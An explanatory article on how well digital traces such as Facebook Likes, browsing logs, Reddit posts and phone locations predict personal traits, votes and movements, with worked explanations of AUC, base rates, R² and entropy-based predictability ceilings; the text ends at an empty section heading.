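# How well personal data predicts individuals, elections and collective action

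## What a behavioural profile is and how predictions about people are scored

Behavioural prediction uses records of what people have done to estimate what they are like and what they will do next. It relies on digital traces, the records that ordinary behaviour leaves on a device or service, such as a Facebook Like, a page visit, a post, a purchase or a location ping. Shops use these traces to choose advertisements, lenders to judge borrowers, and political campaigns to decide whom to contact. Psychologists and computer scientists also study them, partly to learn about people and partly to find out how much the companies could know. Researchers, critics and salespeople disagree about how well behavioural prediction works. Much of the disagreement arises because they use "predict" for several different tasks and measure success in different ways.

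### What goes into a profile

A profile is the collected data about one person together with what a model infers from it. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorts personal data into three kinds. Volunteered data, such as a social network page, is what people create and share on purpose. Observed data, such as the location of a mobile phone, comes from recording people's actions. Inferred data, such as a credit score, comes from analysing the other two kinds.

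The three kinds of data can be wrong in different ways. A volunteered answer may be untrue or ten years old. An observed record is usually accurate about what a device did, but sometimes names the wrong person as its user. An inference is a guess with an error rate, although it may look just as reliable as a date of birth when a company's database lists the two together.

Many kinds of ordinary behaviour can serve as the observed part. In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, Hinds and Joinson (2018) reviewed 327 studies that used automated methods to infer at least one demographic attribute from digital traces. Most used language from tweets, blogs and chat logs. Others used friendship networks, call logs, the apps on a phone, Wi-Fi traffic, listening habits on the music site Last.fm and behaviour in the game World of Warcraft. Gender was the most common target,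 with 241 studies, while 33 examined political orientation.

Some of the data in a profile may come from other people. Friends tend to resemble each other in age, place and interests, so a model can predict something about a person from what their contacts disclose. The British research centre CREST calls this shadow profiling, and cites work showing how to infer the sexuality of people who had never joined the social network.

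### How a model turns traces into guesses

To make inferences, a researcher needs a group of people for whom both the traces and the answers are known. The authors of *Predicting demographics, moral foundations and human values from digital behaviours*

 assembled such a group of 7,633 people, roughly representative of the US population. They gave questionnaires on moral traits and values to these people and joined the answers to records of their web browsing and smartphone use. Their models inferred demographic attributes with good accuracy and did less well on morals and values.

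The best-known example shows the steps. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes through an app that also offered psychological tests. The researchers first built a very large table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 where the person had clicked and 0 elsewhere. They then compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds groups of Likes that tend to occur together. This left each person with up to 100 numbers in place of thousands of mostly empty cells. Finally they fitted a regression, which gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known answer:

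age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The C's are a person's 100 numbers and the β's are the weights. For yes-or-no attributes, the same kind of sum gives a probability.

A model can fit the people it was trained on by learning quirks particular to them, so a fair test needs held-out data, which researchers keep from the model during training. Kosinski and colleagues divided their volunteers into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. Once trained, such a model can make a prediction about a new person from their Likes alone, even if they never took a questionnaire.

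Even a properly run held-out test has two weaknesses. First, the "known" answers may be wrong. The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of Facebook profiles and judged ethnic origin from profile pictures, so the model reproduces those labels, including any mistakes. Second, the test cases come from the same pool as the training cases. These volunteers had an average age of about 26, and 62% were women, so a good score among them is weaker evidence about retired men, or about the same people ten years later.

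### Traits and events, persons and groups

Trait inference means guessing something already true of a person, such as party or personality, while event prediction means guessing something that has not yet happened to them, such as a birth, a job loss or a vote. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) studies event prediction using information from a person's past. Its 2023 preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, defines the task as predicting an outcome that researchers measure after the period in which they collected the data.

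People often use "predict" for both trait inference and event prediction. Kosinski and colleagues write of "predicting" a user's age and whether the user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, although both were settled facts. They also cite an American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping. That is also trait inference, since the woman is already pregnant and her purchases may reflect it. Whether she will still be shopping there in two years is a question about an event, and illness, a move or a cheaper competitor can intervene. A model that guesses from Likes how people voted last year is also doing trait inference. Traits can help predict events, because a lifelong party supporter will probably vote for that party again, but researchers have to test separately how much they help.

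Writers also conflate predictions about individuals with predictions about groups. The World Economic Forum wrote of predicting human attention and activity "at the individual, group and global level", as though these were the same skill. Hinds and Joinson introduce their review of individual attributes by mentioning successful predictions of flu outbreaks, box office takings and election results. A film studio wants to know how many tickets it will sell and doesn't need to know who buys them, but a police officer looking for one dangerous person needs to know who that person is.

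### Reading, forecasting and steering

The public debate conflates the claims that data can reveal what people are like, predict what they will do, and influence what they do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2020) made all three claims in a speech at Davos, published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. He expressed the first as a mock equation, in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to "hack humans". Whoever has enough of each, he said, can know a person's personality type, political views and deepest fears better than the person does. He immediately added that a system with this knowledge "can predict our feelings and decisions, can manipulate our feelings and decisions".

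Shoshana Zuboff (2020) uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy in which companies claim people's experience as raw data. They turn part of that data into "prediction products", which anticipate people's choices, and sell these to business customers. Zuboff identifies Google's clickthrough rate as the first successful prediction product. She also argues that companies discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening in behaviour to push it towards guaranteed outcomes.

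In *Engineering the public*, Zeynep Tufekci (2014) applied the claim about steering behaviour to politics. She examined how computational modelling, combined with persuasive behavioural science and real-time experiments on digital media, affects campaigns and the public sphere. She was also concerned about the new power brokers who own the data or the platforms. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of using Facebook data to target voters, later became the most famous example of this worry.

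None of the three claims follows from another. A doctor may forecast the course of a disease she cannot treat. An advertiser can raise sales with a poster without knowing anything about the individuals who see it. Zuboff's argument also complicates the evidence for forecasting, because a company that pushes people towards an outcome may predict it well without understanding them. The claims also need different tests. Held-out answers can support the first, and outcomes recorded later can support the second. The third requires comparing people who were contacted with similar people who were not, to isolate uplift, the change that the contact caused.

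### What an AUC of 0.85 means

The studies in Hinds and Joinson's review report their results using different measures (percentage accuracy, AUC, precision, recall and F1), so readers cannot compare the scores directly.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people. The model gives everyone a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person for whom the outcome is true scores higher than a randomly chosen person for whom it is false. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kosinski and colleagues obtained 0.85 for party and wrote that their model discriminates between Democrat and Republican "in 85% of cases". Each "case" is a pair of one Democrat and one Republican, and the scores are used to tell which is which. The figure does not mean that the model labels 85 in every 100 people correctly, which is a different and usually harder task.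 A campaign looking at one voter has no second voter known to be from the other party to compare her with, so it must choose a cut-off score and call everyone above it a Democrat.

A model's AUC can differ from the share of people it labels correctly. Suppose it gives two Democrats scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three Republicans scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The Democrat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one Democrat and one Republican, so the AUC is 0.83. If the model labels everyone above 0.6 a Democrat, it mislabels the second Democrat and the first Republican, and gets three of the five people right. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 raises that to four without changing the AUC. In a large population where both parties' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that a cut-off midway between the two averages labels about 77% of each party correctly.

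### Why rare outcomes produce false alarms

The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome is true, and it can greatly change what a score means in practice. Suppose 5% of 10,000 workers, or 500, will lose their jobs in the coming year, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those who will and 80% of those who will not.

| | Will lose job | Will keep job | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
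| Flagged | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, here 400 of 2,300, or 17%. More than four in five of the alarms are false because the model also flags a fifth of the 9,500 people who are not real cases, which adds 1,900 false alarms. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either of them is low, and here it is 0.29.

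Plain accuracy, the share of all 10,000 people correctly labelled, is 80%. A rule that flags nobody would be right 95% of the time, but it would find none of the workers about to lose their jobs. *Observing Consistency in Online Communication Patterns for User Re-Identification* uses this kind of baseline, called ZeroR, which puts every case in the most common class. If half the workers had been about to lose their jobs, the same 80% hit rates would have given a precision of 80%.

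The model in the table is still informative, since the workers it flags have a 17% risk, compared with 5% for workers in general and 1.3% for those it doesn't flag. That may be enough for deciding who gets a leaflet about retraining, but it would be a very poor basis for refusing someone a mortgage.

Real studies can produce similar numbers. Kosinski and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men, in a sample where 4.3% of the men were labelled gay. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between their averages classifies about 80% of each group correctly, but only about 15% of the men it flags are labelled gay. A stricter cut-off would wrongly flag fewer men but miss more of those labelled gay.

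The same arithmetic shows why a group's total can be easier to estimate than each member's outcome. If we know that the job-loss model catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, we can work backwards from the 2,300 flags. If x people will lose their jobs, then 0.8x + 0.2(10,000 − x) = 2,300, and x is 500. That total is exactly right, even though most of the people flagged will not lose their jobs. But the method depends on stable error rates, because individual errors cancel only when they do not all go in the same direction. If the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 22%, the model flags 2,490 people and the same calculation gives about 817 job losses, an overestimate of more than 60%.

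### Explained variation and skill

For quantities such as income, researchers often use held-out R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Zero means no gain and 1 means perfect prediction. A model scores below zero if it does worse than guessing the average for everyone. Some studies report a correlation instead, which looks larger for the same accuracy. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between their actual income and the income a model inferred from their Likes and status updates. Squaring that gives 0.18, so this data accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in income.

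Researchers can apply R² to yes-or-no outcomes by scoring the predicted probabilities, but the scores still depend on the base rate, or how common the outcome is. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* discusses a prediction contest in which 21% of the training cases involved a layoff, 23% job training and 6% an eviction. Predicting the average probability for everyone produces a small squared error for an outcome as rare as eviction and a much larger one for layoffs. The paper therefore argues that the R² values are hard to compare across the three outcomes.

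*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that claims about predictability depend on the information available, so an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of records may be easier to predict from another. For example, a low R² from survey data does not establish how well a phone company could predict the same outcome from its own records.

Finally, skill is how much better a complex model does than a very simple one on the same task. It matters because a simple model, such as one that uses only a customer's basic demographics, often predicts much of the outcome already. When Matz and colleagues added Facebook Likes and status updates to a range of socio-demographic variables, R² for income rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. A buyer who already has the demographics would want to know that increase, because it measures what the Facebook data adds.

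## Inferring traits, party and vote from digital traces

Facebook Likes gave researchers some of their best results in trait inference, but the accuracy depended heavily on the trait. Kosinski and colleagues started with about ten million user-Like pairs and compressed each person's Likes to 100 numbers or fewer before fitting the regressions. The compression mattered because few volunteers had data for some traits. Only 1,350 had taken an intelligence test, so a regression on all 55,814 Likes would have had about 40 weights for each person tested.

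### Party and personality from Likes

The table gives the main results as an AUC for attributes with two possible values and as a correlation, r, for attributes measured on a scale. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between the predicted and measured values, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Attribute | Score |
|---|---:|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 |
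| Gay or heterosexual (men) | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual (women) | AUC 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | AUC 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | r = 0.39 |
| Other personality traits and life satisfaction | r = 0.17 to 0.30 |

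Openness and extraversion belong to the "Big Five", the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. The other three are conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Likes predicted party much better than they predicted even the most predictable personality trait. The results for party and personality are on different scales, but both can be converted into the share of people classified correctly, which would be 50% by chance. Assuming bell curves, the AUC of 0.85 for party corresponds to about 77%. Under a similar assumption, a correlation of 0.43 puts about 64% of people on the right side of the average for openness, and a correlation of 0.30 would put about 60% on the right side.

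Part of the shortfall on personality comes from error in the questionnaires. When people took the questionnaire twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. The model's predictions correlated with a single score at 0.43, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a user's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. A simple calculation supports this. If a test score is a stable trait plus random error, a retest correlation of 0.50 implies that the score correlates with the trait at √0.50, or about 0.71. The model's correlation with the trait would then be 0.43/0.71, or about 0.61. But the test's low reliability on openness makes it easy to match, and for the other traits the model's correlation was only about half the test's retest correlation.

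Most of the useful Likes had no obvious connection with the attribute they predicted. Liking "Curly Fries" or "Thunderstorms" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages weakly associated with being gay, such as "Britney Spears". A single weak association reveals little, but a regression can combine hundreds of them. The researchers also tested how accuracy changed with the number of Likes, using random selections of 1 to 300 Likes from 500 users who had at least 300 each. Even one Like improved the predictions, and each further Like added less than the one before. The median volunteer in the full sample had 68 Likes.

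### What "more accurate than a human" measured

Two years later, the same group compared a model based on Facebook Likes with people who knew the subjects. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used 86,220 volunteers who had rated their own personalities on a 100-item questionnaire. Friends and relatives rated the same volunteers on a 10-item questionnaire. The correlation with the self-ratings was 0.56 for the model's predictions and 0.49 for Facebook friends' ratings.

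The model's lead depended on how many Likes it had. It needed 10 to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015). The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes at the time, enough for the model to do better than a typical relative but not a spouse. For someone with 68 Likes, the median in the 2013 sample, it would have been about as accurate as a friend.

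"More accurate" here means closer to what people reported about themselves. A friend who saw that someone was more anxious than they admitted would have been scored as less accurate. The model also had an advantage because the researchers had trained it to reproduce self-ratings on this questionnaire. The friends had no feedback on how their answers compared with anyone's self-rating, and they had only ten questions in which to express what they knew.

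Youyou and colleagues partly answered this objection by checking the judgments against other facts. The model's personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' scores did, and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings. This is good evidence that Likes contain real information about a person. But Likes may reveal drinking or politics directly, rather than through personality, so a score built from them could predict these outcomes well without being a better measure of personality.

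The result is also unusually strong for this field. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 42 studies in which computers predicted personality from digital data and found an average correlation with self-reports of 0.30. It separately pooled 30 samples, totaling 24,124 individuals, in which people judged others, and found correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. People's correlations were higher than the computer average on every trait, the reverse of the 2015 result. The two sets of studies covered different people and methods, so this was not a direct comparison. Still, it suggests that the 2015 model did well because it had a very large training sample and a long questionnaire to predict, which most other studies lacked.

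Other reviews give similar figures. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and considered these close to the usual upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour of any kind. Accuracy was higher when studies combined several types of trace or added demographics. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining*, which covered only Facebook, found an average correlation of 0.33 and concluded that such predictions were not yet good enough to use on individuals.

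These predictions may still be good enough for choosing an audience. With a correlation of 0.30, the tenth of users whom a model ranks as most extraverted will average about half a standard deviation above the mean in extraversion. An advertiser might find that useful, even though many in the group would be ordinary or even shy.

### German browsing records and a reported vote

*Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's online activity could be used to infer their votes. It studied 1,991 members of a German online panel around the federal election of September 2017. From July to the end of October, software that participants had installed on their computers and phones logged the websites they visited, the apps they opened and the time they spent on each. Participants also answered three surveys. In the last, just after the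 election, they reported whether and how they had voted.

The researchers turned the logs into 11,999 predictors. Most were the time a person spent on one website or app. Others measured general habits, such as using devices at night, or time spent on the 50 most popular German news sites, on public broadcasters and on about 80 populist or "alternative" news sites. They used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the models on three quarters of the panel and tested them on the remaining quarter.

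The researchers chose voters of the right-wing populist party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and of the Greens because these parties stand at opposite ends of German politics, so their supporters seemed likely to have distinctive reading habits that would make them easier to identify. The table shows AUCs for models that used only the traces, only demographic answers from the surveys, or both.

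| Outcome | Traces | Demographics | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voted Green | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.696 |
| Undecided before the election | 0.607 | 0.608 | 0.633 |
| Voted at all | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.654 |
| Voted AfD | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.624 |

Four months of browsing revealed about as much as a short list of facts such as age, education and income. The logs did contain useful information, since the researchers could use them to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.86, people under 25 from the rest with 0.87 and people over 60 with 0.85.

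The rates that Bach and colleagues report imply that the held-out quarter contained 49 AfD voters, and that the model using traces alone found 14 of them and wrongly flagged 40 people who had voted for other parties. The model labelled 80% of voters correctly, whereas a rule that called nobody an AfD voter would have been right for 87%. The model did find some signal, since 26% of the people it flagged had voted AfD, compared with 13% of voters overall. With so few AfD voters in the test, differences of a few hundredths between the columns of the table could easily be due to chance.

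Several features of the study may have lowered the scores. About 1,500 people is a small training set for 12,000 predictors. The models used the names of websites but not the titles of articles or the words people typed into search engines. Some participants may also have misreported their votes, since people are known to overreport voting in surveys. Bach and colleagues accept that Google or a large data broker, with more data over a longer period, might do better. On the other hand, the logs continued for five weeks after election day, so the task was closer to trait inference than to event prediction. A campaign trying to forecast the vote in August would have had less data.

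Low accuracy doesn't remove the privacy problem. Bach and colleagues point out that some companies attribute political views to people anyway, and that users seem to find a wrong guess as intrusive as a correct one.

### How little demographics reveal about American votes

Demographics did no better than browsing in Germany, and they are weak predictors in the United States too. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys that covers every presidential election from 1952 to 2020. They included only respondents who had voted for one of the two main parties. For each election, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of these voters and tested it on the other 20%.

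Using age, gender, race, education and income, the models correctly predicted the choices of 63.9% of voters on average. Adding religion, marital status, region, home ownership and other facts raised this to 67.4%. Even these modest figures overstate the models' skill in landslide years, when guessing that everyone had voted for the winner would have done well.

Exit polls show large differences in how groups vote, and Kim and Zilinsky found such differences too. Race and gender have been correlated with party for decades, and education has become more important in recent elections. These differences can be large even when group membership predicts individual votes poorly, because many members of each group vote the other way. If 60% of graduates vote Democratic and 60% of other people vote Republican, the gap is 20 points, but guessing a person's vote from their education would be right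 only six times in ten.

Accuracy at classifying voters with a 50% cut-off also did not rise significantly between 1952 and 2020, although Americans often describe their politics as increasingly divided by identity. But AUC rose by about 0.0019 a year, or roughly 0.13 over the whole period, which means the models became better at ranking voters from most to least Republican. A campaign that contacts only the people at the top of a ranked list could benefit from that improvement.

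Accuracy rose sharply when Kim and Zilinsky added party identification, which respondents reported on a seven-point scale. It reached about 90% in elections since 1996, but had never exceeded 85% before 1992. Adding opinions on policy issues then raised accuracy by only half a percentage point on average. Party identification, which a voter can state in a word, is therefore the most useful fact for predicting an American's vote, and digital traces are valuable to a campaign largely to the extent that they reveal it.

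Inferring party from traces and then vote from party combines the errors of both steps. Suppose that traces identify party correctly for 77% of people, that party predicts the vote correctly for 90%, and that the errors are independent. Both steps are then right for 69% of people, and for another 2% both are wrong but the errors cancel out. The combined accuracy is about 72%, which is better than demographics but well below the 90% achieved by asking people their party.

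### Why party looked easy and votes looked hard

The AUC was 0.85 for predicting Americans' party and much lower, 0.58, for predicting an AfD vote. The rarity of AfD voters doesn't explain the difference, because AUC doesn't depend on the size of each group.

A better explanation is that the studies compared different groups. Kosinski and colleagues took political views from Facebook profiles and kept only two groups, which they call liberal and conservative in their methods and Democrat and Republican in their results. Their test left out people in the middle, so those people couldn't add errors. Bach and colleagues had to separate AfD voters from voters for all other parties, from the Left to the conservative Christian Democrats. The voters for those other parties have little in common that a model could learn.

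Kim and Zilinsky used demographics to predict Americans' party and were correct about 63% of the time when the choice was Democrat or Republican. Accuracy fell to 56% when they added independents as a third category, and to 25% on the full seven-point scale. The models still did better than random guessing, which would be correct 33% of the time with three categories and 14% with seven. But telling a firm supporter from a wavering one is closer to the seven-category problem.

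Self-selection in the Facebook sample also favoured the model. Only 9,752 of the 58,466 volunteers, about one in six, had a usable political label. People who state their politics on a profile probably also like more political pages than those who leave the field blank. Research on Twitter suggests that such differences can greatly affect accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), cited by Bach and colleagues, found that classifiers were right about more than 90% of politicians and very active political users but only about 65% of ordinary users.

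A Like is also a more explicit signal than a page visit. Liking "Barack Obama" is a public endorsement, while a person may read a newspaper out of habit or for the football scores. Studies of browsing have confirmed the theory of selective exposure, which holds that people seek out news that suits their opinions, but the effects are usually small. If supporters of every party spend most of their time on the same large websites, the hours they spend there will not help predict which party they support.

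These studies differ in all these respects and also in country and sample size, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. More data alone may not close the gap. Facebook has far more data than any academic team, but Bach and colleagues, drawing on a Pew Research Center survey of American users, report that its political labels are about 75% accurate.

### Language models reading ordinary posts

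All these methods need a training set of people whose answers are already known. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not need one because they have learned many associations between culture and politics from their training text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller, openly available Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a piece of writing and asked it to name the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The models saw no labelled examples of Democrats' or Republicans' writing.

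The first set of texts came from Debate.org, a site where users argued for or against a proposition in categories such as politics, religion and music. It contained 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people whose profiles said they were Democrats or Republicans. The second came from Reddit, where users rarely state a party, so the researchers picked 1,000 people from each of two forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and labelled them by forum. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, excluded those from the two source forums, and combined each person's comments in the same forum into one text.

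Given a single text, GPT-4o did only a little better than chance, with an F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It did about as well as chance on the texts where it rated its confidence lowest, but its F1 exceeded 0.8 on those where it rated its confidence highest.

Lee and colleagues used these ratings to combine the predictions from a person's texts. The best method took a majority vote among only the texts on which the model was most confident. For Reddit comments outside political forums, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.61 for a single text to 0.80 for a person. On Debate.org, F1 rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. One likely reason is that the average Debate.org user had written six arguments, while the average Reddit user had contributed to 23 forums. Combining weak guesses works best when there are many of them. For example, if nine independent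 guesses are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time.

Performance also varied by topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 for a person was 0.75 from arguments about politics, 0.74 from religion, 0.70 from science and 0.69 from health. Scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and films. They were higher for topics whose language resembled political language or where many of the same people also debated politics. Both models ranked the topics similarly.

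Some of the informative words were openly political, such as "abortion" and "tax", and others were cultural, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats used "Taylor Swift" much more often than Republicans. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so counting these words would not have distinguished the parties. GPT-4o seems to have used the context in which these words appeared.

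How far GPT-4o improves on older methods depends on the comparison. For single arguments on non-political topics at Debate.org, it scored 0.619 and a logistic regression trained on word frequencies scored 0.612, which was not a significant difference. Its lead was clearer when the researchers judged people by several texts. On non-political Reddit comments, with each method tested on a fifth of the data at a time, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and the best conventional classifier scored 0.62. But the 0.69 relied on weighting GPT-4o's predictions by confidence ratings, and with a simple majority vote it scored 0.64. Lee and colleagues did not weight the conventional classifiers' predictions, although the probabilities from a logistic regression could have been used the same way. The language model's best-supported advantage is therefore that it needs no training set, so anyone who can write a prompt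 can do this kind of profiling.

GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums into topics from their descriptions, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society and r/FOXNEWS under news. Some of its success on the "general" Reddit texts therefore probably came from political talk in supposedly non-political forums. In a stricter test on half of the data, the researchers used a separate classifier to remove anything that looked political. GPT-4o could still infer party from the remaining texts, with a person-level F1 of 0.72 on Reddit and 0.67 on Debate.org.

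The larger doubt is whether the people studied resemble ordinary users. Every Debate.org user in the study enjoyed arguing in public and had declared a party. The Reddit users had posted in a partisan forum and received more upvotes than downvotes there on average, which the researchers required as evidence that fellow partisans accepted them. Selecting such users made the labels more reliable but excluded independents, waverers and people who never discuss politics, who also seem to have been missing from the Facebook test. The Twitter results suggest that accuracy would be considerably lower among ordinary users.

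GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and far more capable models have since appeared. These newer models may score higher, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what a language model can extract from these texts.

Text reveals other attributes too, and demographics are again easier to predict than personality. To study what a chatbot might infer from its users' messages, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used Reddit comments as a substitute. They converted more than a million comments into lists of numbers with a small language model and trained simple classifiers on them. Averaged across forums, the classifiers' F1 scores exceeded those from always guessing the most common answer by 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for whether the writer came from the United States and 0.24 for being under 25. The gain was 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality dimensions from the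 Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into types.

The gains are probably higher than they would be across Reddit as a whole, because Agarwalla and Sayer ran the full test only on combinations of forum and attribute that had looked promising in an initial search. Among the forums tested, one devoted to a personality type was relatively uninformative, perhaps because its members discussed personality in general terms. Forums about personal finance and basic income were informative, since people asking for advice about money often mention their age, sex, job and family.

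## How predictable daily movement and speech are in principle

An accuracy score describes one model trained on one set of records, and a better model might score higher. Some researchers have therefore asked how often the best possible algorithm could correctly predict what a person will do next from a record of their past actions. They have mostly studied movement and writing, because phones and social networks record both as long sequences. They measure how irregular a sequence is and convert the result into an upper limit on accuracy.

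### From entropy to a ceiling

Entropy, the usual measure of irregularity, is the average uncertainty about the next item in a sequence, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A person who chose at random among 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64. An entropy of 0.8 bits equals that of choosing at random among 2^0.8 places, or about 1.7.

The order of visits matters as well as their frequency. Someone who splits their time equally between home and work has an entropy of 1 bit if the order is random, but 0 if they strictly alternate. To capture order, researchers usually use a technique from Lempel-Ziv compression, a method of shrinking computer files. At each point in the sequence, they measure the shortest run of places starting there that has not occurred earlier. If these runs are long, the person keeps repeating old patterns and the entropy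 is low.

Fano's inequality, a result in information theory, links entropy to accuracy. For a person with entropy S who moves among N places, the ceiling P is the solution of

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P, in this case whether the guess is right. The other term covers the wrong guesses, when the person could be in any of the remaining N − 1 places. Together they give the most uncertainty that can remain if an algorithm is right with probability P.

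Suppose S is 0.8 bits and N is 50, so log₂(N − 1) is 5.61. The right-hand side is 0.40 + 0.08 × 5.61 = 0.85 if P is 0.92, which is slightly above S, and 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.61 = 0.76 if P is 0.93, which is slightly below it. The solution is 0.926, or about 0.93. An algorithm that was right 95% of the time would leave at most 0.57 bits of uncertainty, so no such algorithm can exist for a person whose movements have an entropy of 0.8 bits.

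### The 93% figure

The best-known upper limit on how predictable people's movements are comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). The researchers used three months of billing records for 50,000 people, chosen from about ten million mobile phone customers. The records showed the nearest tower each time a person used the phone, and towers covered about 3 square kilometres on average. The researchers treated each person's movements as an hour-by-hour sequence of towers.

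A typical person's phone gave no location for about 70% of the hours. Song and colleagues checked their method on 100 people whose location they knew every hour, then used it to estimate what the entropy would have been with complete records. After they dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, entropy for the other 45,000 was typically 0.8 bits, and the ceiling on prediction accuracy was close to 93%. Nobody's ceiling was below 80%, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

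Song and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 93% on how accurately any algorithm could predict which phone tower a person would be near in the next hour. No algorithm had reached that limit, and they made no predictions themselves. The study covered only location, but Northeastern University, where Song worked, announced it under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). Song and colleagues also calculated that people were in their most usual place for a given hour of the week 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night. They used the same records to identify the usual places and to calculate these figures, so this was not a test on held-out data.

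### Staying put and going somewhere new

Much of the 93% comes from people not moving. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) used phone location data from 604 people in a study of Danish students. It found a ceiling of 95.5% on prediction accuracy for hourly intervals and areas about as large as Song's. Guessing that each person would stay in the same area was right 88.3% of the time.

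They then removed the time spent at each place and asked only where a person would go next. The highest possible accuracy fell to 71.1%. A Markov model, which guesses the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 39.8% of the time.

In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) studied 454 people from the same Danish project and found a similar drop, from 95% for the next 15 minutes to 68% for the next place. None of their models for the next place reached 45% accuracy. Adding data on calls and text messages to a person's current location and the time barely improved the predictions.

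New places accounted for much of the difficulty. Between 20% and 25% of the students' stops were at places they had not visited before in the records, and about 70% of the places they visited appeared only once. The number of new places stayed at around four a week, even after months of recording. A model that chooses among places a person has already visited gets every stop at a new place wrong. Cuttone and colleagues tried to predict just whether the next stop would be somewhere new. Their best model identified 65% of the stops at new places, but when it predicted a new place, it was right only 30% of the time. Students may explore more than older people with a fixed workplace, so these rates may not apply to everyone.

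The size of a "place" also changes the ceiling. Smolak, Siła-Nowicka and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability*, analysed phone locations for 500 Londoners at many resolutions. The ceiling for predicting someone's next place was 36% to 47% at the finest scale, depending on how they grouped locations, and passed 70% once places were about a kilometre across. The ceiling for predicting where someone would be in the next time interval ranged from 88% to 99.9%. If the whole of London counted as one place, an algorithm could be right nearly every time, but its predictions would not be useful.

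### Accuracies achieved since

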